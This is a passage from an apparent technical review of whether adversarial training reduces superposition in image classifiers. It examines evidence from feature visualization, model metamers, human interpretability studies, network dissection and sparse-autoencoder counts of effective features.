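so rotating the layer leaves the search unchanged. Someone could mix the robust network's neurons together in this way until each responded to many unrelated things, and the recovered images would be the same.

In the third experiment, Engstrom and colleagues studied single units by maximising one activation at a time for 200 steps, starting from noise and from various photographs. The standard network gave abstract patterns or images close to the starting point. The robust network gave recognisable patterns, and a given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images. By stopping the search early, they could add stripes or red limbs to an existing photograph. The robust network's images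 were also clearer than those from a standard VGG16, a network known for good visualizations, even when they used jitter and rotation to improve the VGG16 images.

For two randomly chosen units of the robust network, the visualization showed the same concept as the three test images that activated the unit most. This comparison is better evidence of what a unit means than the clarity of the visualization, but it covers only two units.

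### Realistic images from class scores

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same approach to generate realistic pictures. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of its training images and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then changed the pixels, within an L2 limit, to lower the classifier's loss for that class. The search is deterministic, so the variety comes from the random starting images.

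Santurkar and colleagues scored the generated images in two ways. The Inception Score is high when another classifier confidently assigns the images to a wide range of classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier scored 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse on this measure, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the two measures disagree because their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer to other classifiers and make them overconfident.

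Santurkar and colleagues used the same classifier, with small changes to the objective, to fill in missing regions, sharpen low-resolution pictures and turn sketches into animals. They could also paint in grass or sky by maximising one hidden activation within a selected region. The results depend on what the classifier has learned. An L∞-robust classifier for horses and zebras failed to turn one animal into the other, and they attributed this to the classifier relying on something other than the animals, such as the background.

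Class scores are a good test of whether a clear picture means that a unit responds consistently to one kind of photograph, because we know what each score is trained to detect. The robust ImageNet classifier that produced these pictures was 45% accurate, while the standard ResNet-50 in Engstrom and colleagues' comparison was 76% accurate, so the standard network's class scores detect their classes in photographs more reliably. Yet plain gradient ascent on a standard network's class score produces noise. The clarity of the picture must therefore depend on something other than how consistently the unit responds.

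In later work on image synthesis, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model and attributes the better images to the classifier's more informative gradients. *MAGIC* (2022), which also generates images from a classifier, describes gradients that become more structured as ε increases.

### Model metamers

Most of these judgements were made by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested people systematically in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some layer of a model, though its pixels may be very different. If the model ignores the same differences that people ignore, people should still recognise the object in its metamers.

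To make each metamer, Feather and colleagues started from noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A and A′ are the model's activations for the photograph and the metamer. They kept a metamer only if the model gave it the same class as the photograph and the two sets of activations matched far better than those of random pairs of images. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. On ordinary photographs, participants in an earlier laboratory version of the task were right about 89% of the time, and online participants did at least as well.

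People could fully recognise metamers from the early layers of most models. In all ten standard models, recognition fell with depth, and at the last layers it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing, although the models still classified the metamers correctly. People recognised metamers from each of the five adversarially trained models significantly more often than those from standard models. The effect was large (a partial η² of about 0.85 or more, where 1 would mean that training type explained all of the relevant variation), but metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs.

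Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. Kaur and colleagues did get recognisable images from a network trained on noise, but they used much more noise. Their noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.25, whereas a perturbation of L2 length 3, spread over a whole ImageNet picture, changes each pixel value by only about 0.008.

If adversarial training reduces superposition, and this makes models robust and their metamers recognisable, then more robust models should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional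 network. The first blurred its activations before downsampling them, and the second began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often. Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but robustness itself does not seem to be the reason. A defender of the superposition account could reply that these models became robust in different ways, only some of which reduce superposition.

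Feather and colleagues found that other models also failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, but did better with a robust network's. They concluded that each standard model ignores some differences between images that other models don't, and that adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncrasies. Superposition could be one source of them, if feature directions overlap differently in each network.

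In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) removed many idiosyncrasies without retraining any networks. They optimised one image to match the activations of several networks, switching between them every ten steps. A group of four standard convolutional networks gave recognisable metamers even at 80% of the networks' depth. At this depth, other classifiers recognised the ensemble metamers about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the earlier experiments. The images improved because the search had to match several networks at once, and any superposition in those networks stayed in place, as it does when gradients are averaged over noisy copies.

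### Why a clear picture can come from a unit with several meanings

All the methods described so far change pixels by following the input gradient, so a cleaner gradient improves the picture regardless of what the unit responds to.

Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two detectors' outputs, one for dog snouts and one for suspension bridges. If the starting noise happens to look slightly more like a snout, the gradient comes entirely from the snout detector. Each step then makes the image more snout-like, and the search ends with a snout and no trace of a bridge. The snout might look excellent in a robust network, while the same unit in a standard network might produce speckle. This difference would come from the gradients, since the unit has two meanings in both networks. If the unit instead added the two outputs, the image might show a mixture. A mixed image is therefore evidence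 that a unit has several meanings, but a clean image is only weak evidence that it has one.

However, the advantage of robust models doesn't depend entirely on searching with gradients. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many images, keeps the best and varies them. A generative network produced the images, so they stayed fairly close to natural ones. When the algorithm searched for the images that most excited a class unit, people classified the robust network's images about as accurately as photographs, and did much worse with the standard network's. Robust models must therefore differ in which images excite their units, as well as in how easily a gradient can find those images. This isn't evidence about how many meanings a unit has, because training gave each class unit the same single target in both networks.

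Tausani and colleagues then searched for images that kept a class unit's activation about the same while changing an earlier representation as much as possible. When they changed the pixels, people recognised the L2-robust network's images far more often than the standard network's. When they changed deeper layers instead, the gap narrowed, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. With L∞ training, other robust networks recognised the images equally well or better as the changed layer got deeper. If adversarial training cleaned up the hidden layers in general, we would not obviously expect the decline under L2 training.

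Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, gave a more basic reason for caution: a visualization can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to a standard network. Let F be the activation of a unit that detects feathers and D that of a unit that detects doughnuts. Let E be a detector that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. With a large constant k, they built a new unit equivalent to

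A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is zero and A = F. During visualization, E = 0, so the second term is zero and A = D. In photographs, the unit responds only to feathers, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues modified every unit in the last layer of the Inception-V1 network in this way, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

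Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact circuit, so the same paper also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. It generated a visualization for each class unit, fed the image back into the network and compared the activations with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for a class's visualization differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as activations for photographs of different classes differed from one another. They became more similar only in the last third. The network therefore reached a high class score for the visualizations through different processing from the one it uses for photographs.

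Geirhos and colleagues also proved that this problem has no general solution. A visualization approximates the input that activates a unit most. Suppose someone knows that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and knows which images produce each extreme. They could predict 5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 5. No method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another possible unit has the same extremes but behaves very differently in between. A unit can therefore have a second meaning that appears at intermediate activations and that images of its extremes don't show.

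### Testing for more than one meaning

Several visualizations of the same unit are more informative than one. In the snout and bridge example, suppose 20% of random starting images lead to a bridge. A single picture then misses the bridge 80% of the time, but ten pictures from independent starts all show the same thing only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ + 0.2¹⁰). A unit with one meaning would always give ten matching pictures, so ten matches multiply the odds that the unit has one meaning by about nine. A single clear picture doesn't change those odds if both kinds of unit produce clear pictures equally often. The agreement Engstrom and colleagues found between different starting images is therefore better evidence of a single meaning than the quality of the pictures.

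Random starts may never lead to a unit's weaker meaning, so it helps to search for variety deliberately. Tausani and colleagues do something close to this by looking for images that differ as much as possible while keeping a unit active, and they showed that their method also works on units in hidden layers. But varied images are not enough to establish that a unit has several meanings, since pictures of a snout from the front and from the side differ greatly in their pixels but show the same thing.

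The pictures also need to match the unit's natural exemplars, the dataset images that activate it most strongly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining visualizations with dataset images, though they warn that someone can manipulate those too. Even in an unmanipulated network, looking only at the top few images can mislead. Suppose snouts appear in one image out of 1,000 and activate the unit at strength 10, while bridges appear in one out of 100 and activate it at strength 4. In a set of 100,000 images, the 100 strongest are all snouts, but bridges contribute 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 to the unit's total activation and snouts only 100 × 10 = 1,000. Bridges would then account for 80% of the unit's activity without appearing in the top exemplars or a typical visualization. A fair comparison would sample images from across the range of activation, and use the same number of units, starting images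 and exemplars for the standard and robust networks.

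## Can people recognise what single neurons in robust models respond to?

People can often recognise what a neuron in a robust model responds to, but when they judge from photographs, they do about equally well with neurons in standard models. The most direct evidence comes from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which tested how well people understood single units in nine image classifiers. These included a standard ResNet-50 and one trained against L2 attacks, so we can compare networks with the same architecture but different training.

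### A choice between two photographs

The study used a task that Borowski and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly, and on the other side nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating images. A unit's interpretability score is the proportion of correct choices, so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

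Zimmermann and colleagues ran the task in two versions. The nine images on each side were photographs from ImageNet (natural exemplars) in one version and generated images (feature visualizations) in the other. The two images in the middle were photographs in both versions, so the second version measures whether feature visualizations help people predict how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's feature visualization can be completely unrelated to how it responds to photographs.

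For each model, Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, because sampling from all units would have favoured later layers, which usually have more units. In each version, 63people completed 40 trials per model, so 30 people saw each unit, and nobody saw the same unit twice. The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first had to solve practice trials, and five obvious trials hidden among the real ones were used to detect inattention. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the checks. Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses and images as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability dataset, which covers 767 units.

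Researchers had developed the usual visualization settings for a single network, GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted one setting separately for each unit. This setting controls a diversity term, which pushes the images generated for a unit to differ from one another, so that they can show several meanings if the unit has them. The team searched for the largest diversity weight at which the generated images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

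### Adversarial training helped only with visualizations

People understood the robust ResNet-50 significantly better than the standard one when they were shown feature visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues call the gain "substantial", though they plot the models' averages without giving exact figures. They made visualizations for seven of the nine models and left out the two vision transformers because no generally accepted method existed for them. The robust ResNet-50 significantly outperformed every other model except GoogLeNet, which had only standard training, so a network can have helpful visualizations without being robust.

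With natural exemplars, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The analysis used Conover's test, which compares models by the ranks of their units' scores, with Holm's correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that none of the design choices they compared, including the training scheme, made units easier to interpret. Exemplars were far more helpful than visualizations for every model that had both, including the robust one.

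The distinction between natural exemplars and visualizations matters because only visualizations depend on the input gradient. To find natural exemplars, we run the network forwards on each photograph and keep the ones that activate the unit most. If people can see something these photographs have in common, that is a fact about what the unit responds to. Adversarial training could improve visualizations, however, without changing what the unit responds to.

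If robust training gave each neuron fewer meanings, we would expect some gain with photographs too, and a score of 80% left room for one. If both versions mainly measured how many meanings a unit has, units that were easy with photographs should also have been easy with visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues found a moderate correlation between single units' scores on the two versions for a few models, but no general trend.

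Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye that the robust network's visualizations in the previous section were clearer. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that people also learn more from such images about how the units respond to real photographs.

### What the test could miss

The test probably can't detect a modest fall in the number of meanings per neuron, because people can do well on a neuron with several meanings as long as each appears among the nine exemplars. The lack of a gain with photographs therefore probably doesn't count heavily against the superposition account.

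Suppose a unit has K equally common themes, such as snouts, bridges and wheels. Suppose also that participants choose correctly whenever at least one of the nine exemplars shares the theme of the strongly activating photograph, and guess otherwise. The chance that all nine show other themes is (1 − 1/K)⁹, so the expected score is

1 − ½(1 − 1/K)⁹

A unit with one theme scores 100%, a unit with two scores 99.9%, and a unit with five still scores 93%. Going from two themes to one would halve the number of meanings but barely change the score. Real participants may find mixed sets of images confusing, which would make the task more sensitive to the number of themes than this calculation implies. Even so, a high score shows only that people can match a unit's strongest images to one another, not that the unit has a single meaning.

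The sample size also limits what the study could detect. Zimmermann and colleagues planned it to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points, which they considered practically relevant. In their pilot, scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. With that spread and 84 units per model, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/84) ≈ 2.3 points. Its 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 4.5 points either way, and further after correcting for 36 comparisons. Adversarial training could have improved the true score by three or four points without producing a significant result.

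These results cover only the extremes of each unit's range, since the strongly activating images came from roughly the top 200 of about a million ImageNet photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried harder versions of the task, taking the two photographs in the middle from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. Even there, accuracy with exemplars fell sharply, and accuracy with visualizations fell nearly to chance. A unit's moderate responses may therefore involve patterns that its top exemplars don't show, like the bridges in the earlier example. The researchers ran the harder versions only on the standard ResNet-50 and on one trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with captions. If robust neurons have fewer meanings, people's accuracy should fall less at moderate activations, but nobody has tested this on the robust network.

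Zimmermann and colleagues also assume that features lie along single neurons. They state this assumption and note that people's better-than-chance scores are compatible with other arrangements. *Network Dissection* (2017) showed that rotating a layer's activations can make its units uninterpretable without making the layer less useful for telling classes apart. Adversarial training could therefore reduce the number of features per dimension without aligning the remaining features with neurons, and the neurons would be no easier to interpret.

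Finally, the study included only one robust model. These limits make the result weak evidence against the superposition account. Suppose a visible gain with photographs had a 50% chance under that account and a 20% chance under an account based only on cleaner gradients. Seeing no gain would then multiply the odds in favour of superposition by 50/80, or about 0.6.

### An automated version of the test

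Paying people to judge every unit in a network is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced them with an image-similarity model in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They used DreamSim, which researchers had tuned to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures are. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating exemplars, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two photographs to sort. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of exemplars, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

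σ( α [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and the constant α sets how confident the choice is. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong exemplars and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.4 to both. The expression in square brackets is then 0.3, which is positive, so the method favours the correct choice. The average over 20 such trials is the unit's machine interpretability score.

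The score closely matched the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 with the human averages across the models in the earlier study. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated as the maximum possible given the noise in the human data. They also used the score to select untested units from two networks, 42 with the highest scores and 42 with the lowest from each. New participants found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen units and the low-scoring ones harder.

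Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The robust ResNet-50 ranked below the standard ResNet-50, and it also ranked lower when they compared models by their least interpretable units, using the 5th percentile of each model's scores. The gap must be modest, since the averages of all 835 models lie between about 0.80 and 0.91. Still, this comparison covers all the units in the layers they examined instead of 84, which makes it less likely that the human study missed a large benefit because of an unlucky sample.

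The result is also surprising because, across the 835 models, more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, so if the robust ResNet-50 had followed this trend, it would have scored higher than the standard one.

The other models in the collection that were trained on adversarial examples are an Inception-v3, an Inception-ResNet-v2 and three EfficientNets. The EfficientNets used AdvProp, which mixes adversarial and clean images to improve accuracy, so they are a poor test of the effects of robustness. The collection also contains standard versions of all five, but the paper does not compare them with the adversarially trained versions.

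Another of the paper's results fits the superposition hypothesis better. If neurons are hard to interpret because too many features share too few dimensions, neurons in wider layers should be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel did find higher interpretability scores in layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network. But scores also tended to rise with depth, and later layers are often wider, so width may not be the cause.

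When a standard ResNet-50 was trained, the score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, or pass through the data, and then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. If they are right, units can become easier to interpret because they detect simpler things, even if the number of meanings per unit stays the same. This may apply to robust networks, whose neurons seem to detect simpler things.

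### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Network dissection labels what a neuron detects by comparing its activations with photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron and concept, it computes the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the active region and the outlined region overlap divided by the total area they cover. A neuron that is active on exactly the pixels labelled "dog" would have an IoU of 1 for that concept. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU.

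Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) applied this method to robust networks in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 against L2 attacks with ε = 3 and compared each with its standard version. The comparison used about 1,400 concepts and more than 10,000 channels in each set of three networks. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors and increased texture detectors by 34%, but reduced object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In AlexNet, it more than doubled colour detectors and reduced object detectors by 28%. Among its object detectors, the robust AlexNet had fewer for dogs, cats and people and more for simple things such as sky (40 more channels) and ceilings (12 more).

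Chen and colleagues also counted how many concepts each neuron detected with an IoU of at least 0.01, which is the study's closest measure of polysemanticity. The average was 14% lower in the robust AlexNet than in the standard one (22.43 against 26.07), and ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. The images that most activated "striped" channels in the standard AlexNet included curly patterns and dog faces, while those in the robust network were more consistently striped. Chen and colleagues argued that neurons which respond to fewer kinds of input give an attacker less to exploit, and that a robust network would therefore need more neurons to do the same work. Their argument resembles the superposition account, though it appeared two years before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

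The count is only a rough guide to the number of meanings, because the threshold is so low. If a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels and a concept covers 1,000, an overlap of just 20 pixels is enough to pass, since 20/1,980 is just over 0.01. The concepts also overlap, so a neuron that responds only to dog faces could pass the threshold for "dog", "head", "muzzle" and "ear", and appear to have four meanings. Stripes have no comparable set of named parts. The shift from objects to textures could therefore lower the average count even if every neuron had one meaning before and after.

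The shift also occurs without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs, in which an algorithm had replaced the original textures with random ones. This network also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard network. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs partly reversed the shift, with texture detectors decreasing and object and part detectors increasing. Neurons may therefore change roles because the usual textures have become unreliable, whether through adversarial attacks or stylisation.

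Some of the robustness seems to arise before the network represents any objects. The filters of the robust AlexNet and GoogLeNet were much smoother than those of the standard versions, with about 40% less variation between neighbouring weights, though the robust ResNet-50's filters were slightly less smooth on average. When Chen and colleagues added noise to photographs, the first-layer activations of the robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while those of the standard AlexNet became noisier. This fits the alternative mentioned at the start, in which changes to the early layers make a network robust without reducing superposition.

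There are also more general reasons to be cautious about the labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples in the original work on network dissection matched their concepts with an IoU of only about 30%. In the ResNet, few units exceeded 4% for any concept, and up to 37 units shared the label "airplane". A label such as "striped" also doesn't fully describe what a neuron does for the network. Chen and colleagues tested the role of individual channels by switching them off one at a time and using pictures whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. In the robust AlexNet, channels labelled as texture detectors mattered about as much for recognising shapes as for textures.

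### Scores that could count meanings

A more suitable measure would group a neuron's exemplars and check whether the groups show different things. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes such a measure. The measure uses a foundation model, such as a version of CLIP, to turn each exemplar into a vector that reflects its content. A neuron counts as polysemantic if subsets of its exemplars have vectors that point in clearly different directions. The exemplars of a neuron that responds to snouts and bridges would form two such groups, so this measure could distinguish one theme from two, which the two-choice task can hardly do.

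The SemanticLens experiments used ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers, and no results from this measure, or from similar monosemanticity scores, appear to have been published for adversarially trained models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) tests whether monosemantic features make models more robust to noise and unfamiliar data, not whether adversarial training produces such features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers, but none was adversarially trained, and the participants judged features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

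Running such a score on the two ResNet-50s would be easy, but the shift towards textures could bias the result. The strongest images for the robust AlexNet's striped channels included tools, grids and zebras. A person can see that they all have stripes, but a model that mainly encodes objects might separate them into three groups, which would make the neuron look polysemantic. Anyone making the comparison should first check the score against people's judgements of texture and colour detectors, then compare neurons that detect similar things in the two networks.

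## Do sparse autoencoders find less superposition in robust image models?

Tests of single neurons can't distinguish a network with fewer features from one whose features merely line up with its neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this problem because their dictionary entries can point in any direction, so rotating a layer's activations doesn't affect how well an SAE can reconstruct them.

Two groups have used SAEs to compare robust and standard image classifiers and reached different conclusions. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of robust classifiers more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimated how many features each layer carries and found that adversarial training lowered the number in some networks and raised it in others.

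### Reconstruction error in ImageNet classifiers

Gorton and Lewis began with toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, where they could count the features directly. Across models trained on data of different sparsity, features per dimension correlated with vulnerability to attack at about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. The remaining features kept a similar geometric arrangement, but when Gorton and Lewis compared one standard model with one robust model, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard one. Features per dimension did not fully determine robustness. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features would predict, and vulnerability dipped at the point where models arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness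 depends on which features overlap as well as on how many features there are.

For real classifiers, Gorton and Lewis used SAEs instead. They took ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and the others with adversarial training at L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the output of each of the ResNet's four stages, with eight times as many dictionary entries as the stage had channels. Some SAEs had a penalty on activity, and others were TopK SAEs with k = 8, 16 or 32, which set the same limit on L0 for every classifier.

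Gorton and Lewis also standardised each classifier's activations by their own mean and standard deviation. Without this step, a classifier could get a lower error just by having smaller activations. If one classifier's activations were half as large as another's but otherwise identical, its squared error would be a quarter as large, even though both had the same features.

At each value of k, the more robust the classifier, the lower its reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis show this in a plot but don't state the size of the differences. The consistent ordering is more convincing than a single comparison between a robust and a standard model. If robustness had no effect, the four errors would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Finding the same order at all three values of k adds less evidence than it seems to, because all three use the same four classifiers.

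Gorton and Lewis give three reasons to expect higher error when a layer has more superposition:

- **More features in total.** A dictionary of fixed size may not have an entry for every feature. If a layer has 6,000 features and the dictionary has 4,096 entries, at least 1,904 features have no entry of their own.
- **More features active at once.** If 20 features are active at one position in an image, a TopK SAE with k = 16 has no room for at least four of them. If only ten are active, it has room for them all.
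- **More overlap between features.** Suppose two features' directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. When the first feature has a strength of 10, the activations have a projection of 3 on the second feature's direction, even if the second feature is absent. An encoder that reads each feature along its own direction must either report the absent feature as active or ignore anything below 3, and so miss the second feature when it is only weakly present.

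They could think of no other change in a classifier that would lower the reconstruction error, although activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. They argue that the superposition hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation for it. But they acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition directly in a real classifier, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

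They also call the networks ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. Either the name or the widths must be wrong. The stages of a ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, and Stevinson and colleagues give 512 as the width of its final representation. A revision in September 2025 fixed a plotting bug elsewhere in the paper but did not change these widths. The comparison between levels of robustness still holds if all four classifiers had the same architecture, but the size of the dictionaries is uncertain. The dictionary for the last stage had 4,096 entries if the network was a ResNet-18 and 16,384 if it was a ResNet-50.

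### Attacked images activate more dictionary entries

If attacks work through interference, they should activate features that the image doesn't contain, and each of these features can then interfere with others in later layers. To test this, Gorton and Lewis counted the active dictionary entries (L0) for 100,000 clean images and for images attacked with either PGD or a one-step attack.

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
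|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD raised the count by 12% to 39% in the stages up to the third and nearly tripled it in the last. The one-step attack had its largest effect in the early layers and almost none in the last stage. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD, which adjusts the image over many steps, can exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer.

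Gorton and Lewis describe the network only as a ResNet-18 and don't say whether it had standard or adversarial training. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how attacks work, but not about whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Testing that would require the same counts for a standard and a robust network under attacks of the same size. They also don't report counts for random noise. An SAE trained on ordinary photographs might need more entries for any unfamiliar activations, whether or not interference produced them.

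Stevinson and colleagues included random noise in a preliminary experiment on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used the image encoder of a CLIP model with standard training, along with SAEs that other researchers had trained for it. These SAEs had 49,152 entries for 768 dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues first replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the network classify the image, to check whether the SAEs preserve the effect of an attack. All the attacks in the test had succeeded, so accuracy on the attacked images started at 0%. It rose to only 1% or 2% when they replaced layer 2, 5 or 8, and to 11% for layer 11. Most of what makes an attack succeed is therefore in the part of the activations that the SAE can reconstruct, which supports using SAEs to study attacks. They then compared the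 active entries for clean, attacked and noisy images, but they presented this as exploratory and left the effects of adversarial training to future work.

### How to calculate effective features

Bereska and colleagues looked at how an SAE's activity is spread over its dictionary instead of how well it reconstructs the activations. They ran many images through the network and added up the activation of each dictionary entry. If zᵢₛ is the activation of entry i on sample s, that entry's share of the total is

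pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼₛ|

They then calculated the entropy of these shares, which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly, and took its exponential:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

F is the number of effective features. If n entries have equal shares, then H(p) = log n and F = n. The measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons. In a convolutional layer, N is the number of channels, and the sums cover every position in every image, so an edge detector active all over a picture counts as one feature.

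For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE uses four dictionary entries.

| Shares of total activation | Effective features (F) | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The SAE uses four entries in every row, but F falls as one of them comes to dominate. F can be much smaller than the number of entries used. In one layer of a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found about 21,000 entries that were active at some point but only 5,600 effective features.

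They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a layer is in superposition when F/N is above 1. In toy models, the SAE-based estimate correlated at 0.94 with a reference value that they calculated from the models' weights. They still recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, because its absolute value depends on the size and settings of the SAE.

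Earlier work had found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes neurons polysemantic because networks spread each feature over several neurons as a backup. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout also reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%. They suggest that the backup copies leave room for fewer features. If they are right, a network can have fewer effective features and also have neurons that are harder to interpret, so a fall in F under adversarial training would not be enough to explain why people find robust models easier to interpret.

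### Effective features in small networks

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They also tested whether the effect depends on task difficulty and network size. They began with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and varied the number of classes from two to ten.

Some of their networks had a single hidden layer, with 8, 32, 128 or 512 neurons in the fully connected versions and 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters in the convolutional ones. Others had several layers. They trained each network with ε at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, using 40-step PGD attacks. They trained a separate SAE on each layer, with four times as many dictionary entries as the layer had neurons or channels. They measured F on clean images and on images attacked at the same ε as in training.

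To summarise the results, they fitted a straight line to F as a function of ε and divided its slope by the value of F at ε = 0. Suppose a standard network has 100 effective features, and networks trained with ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have 90, 80 and 70. The slope is −100 per unit of ε, so the normalised slope is −1. A positive value would mean that adversarial training adds effective features. For networks with several layers, they averaged the layers' slopes, giving more weight to layers with more parameters.

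Harder tasks had lower slopes. The multi-layer networks gained effective features with two classes, reaching up to twice the number in the standard network, but lost up to 60% with ten classes, especially in early layers. Bereska and colleagues ranked tasks with two, three, five and ten classes from 1 to 4 and found that each step up lowered the normalised slope by 0.745 ± 0.122 on average. For example, a network that gains 30% at ε = 0.3 with two classes has a slope of 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. With ten classes, three steps up, we would expect a slope of 1 − 3 × 0.745 ≈ −1.24, which is a 37% loss at the same ε.

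Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST, also gave lower slopes, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Larger networks had higher slopes. Among the single-layer networks, those with 8 neurons or filters lost effective features on every task, while the largest, with 512 neurons or 64 filters, gained them even with ten classes. The normalised slope rose by 0.220 ± 0.037 per unit of log size. If this is the natural logarithm, going from 8 neurons to 512 raises the slope by 0.22 × ln 64 ≈ 0.9. At ε = 0.3, that would be enough to turn a 14% loss into a 13% gain.

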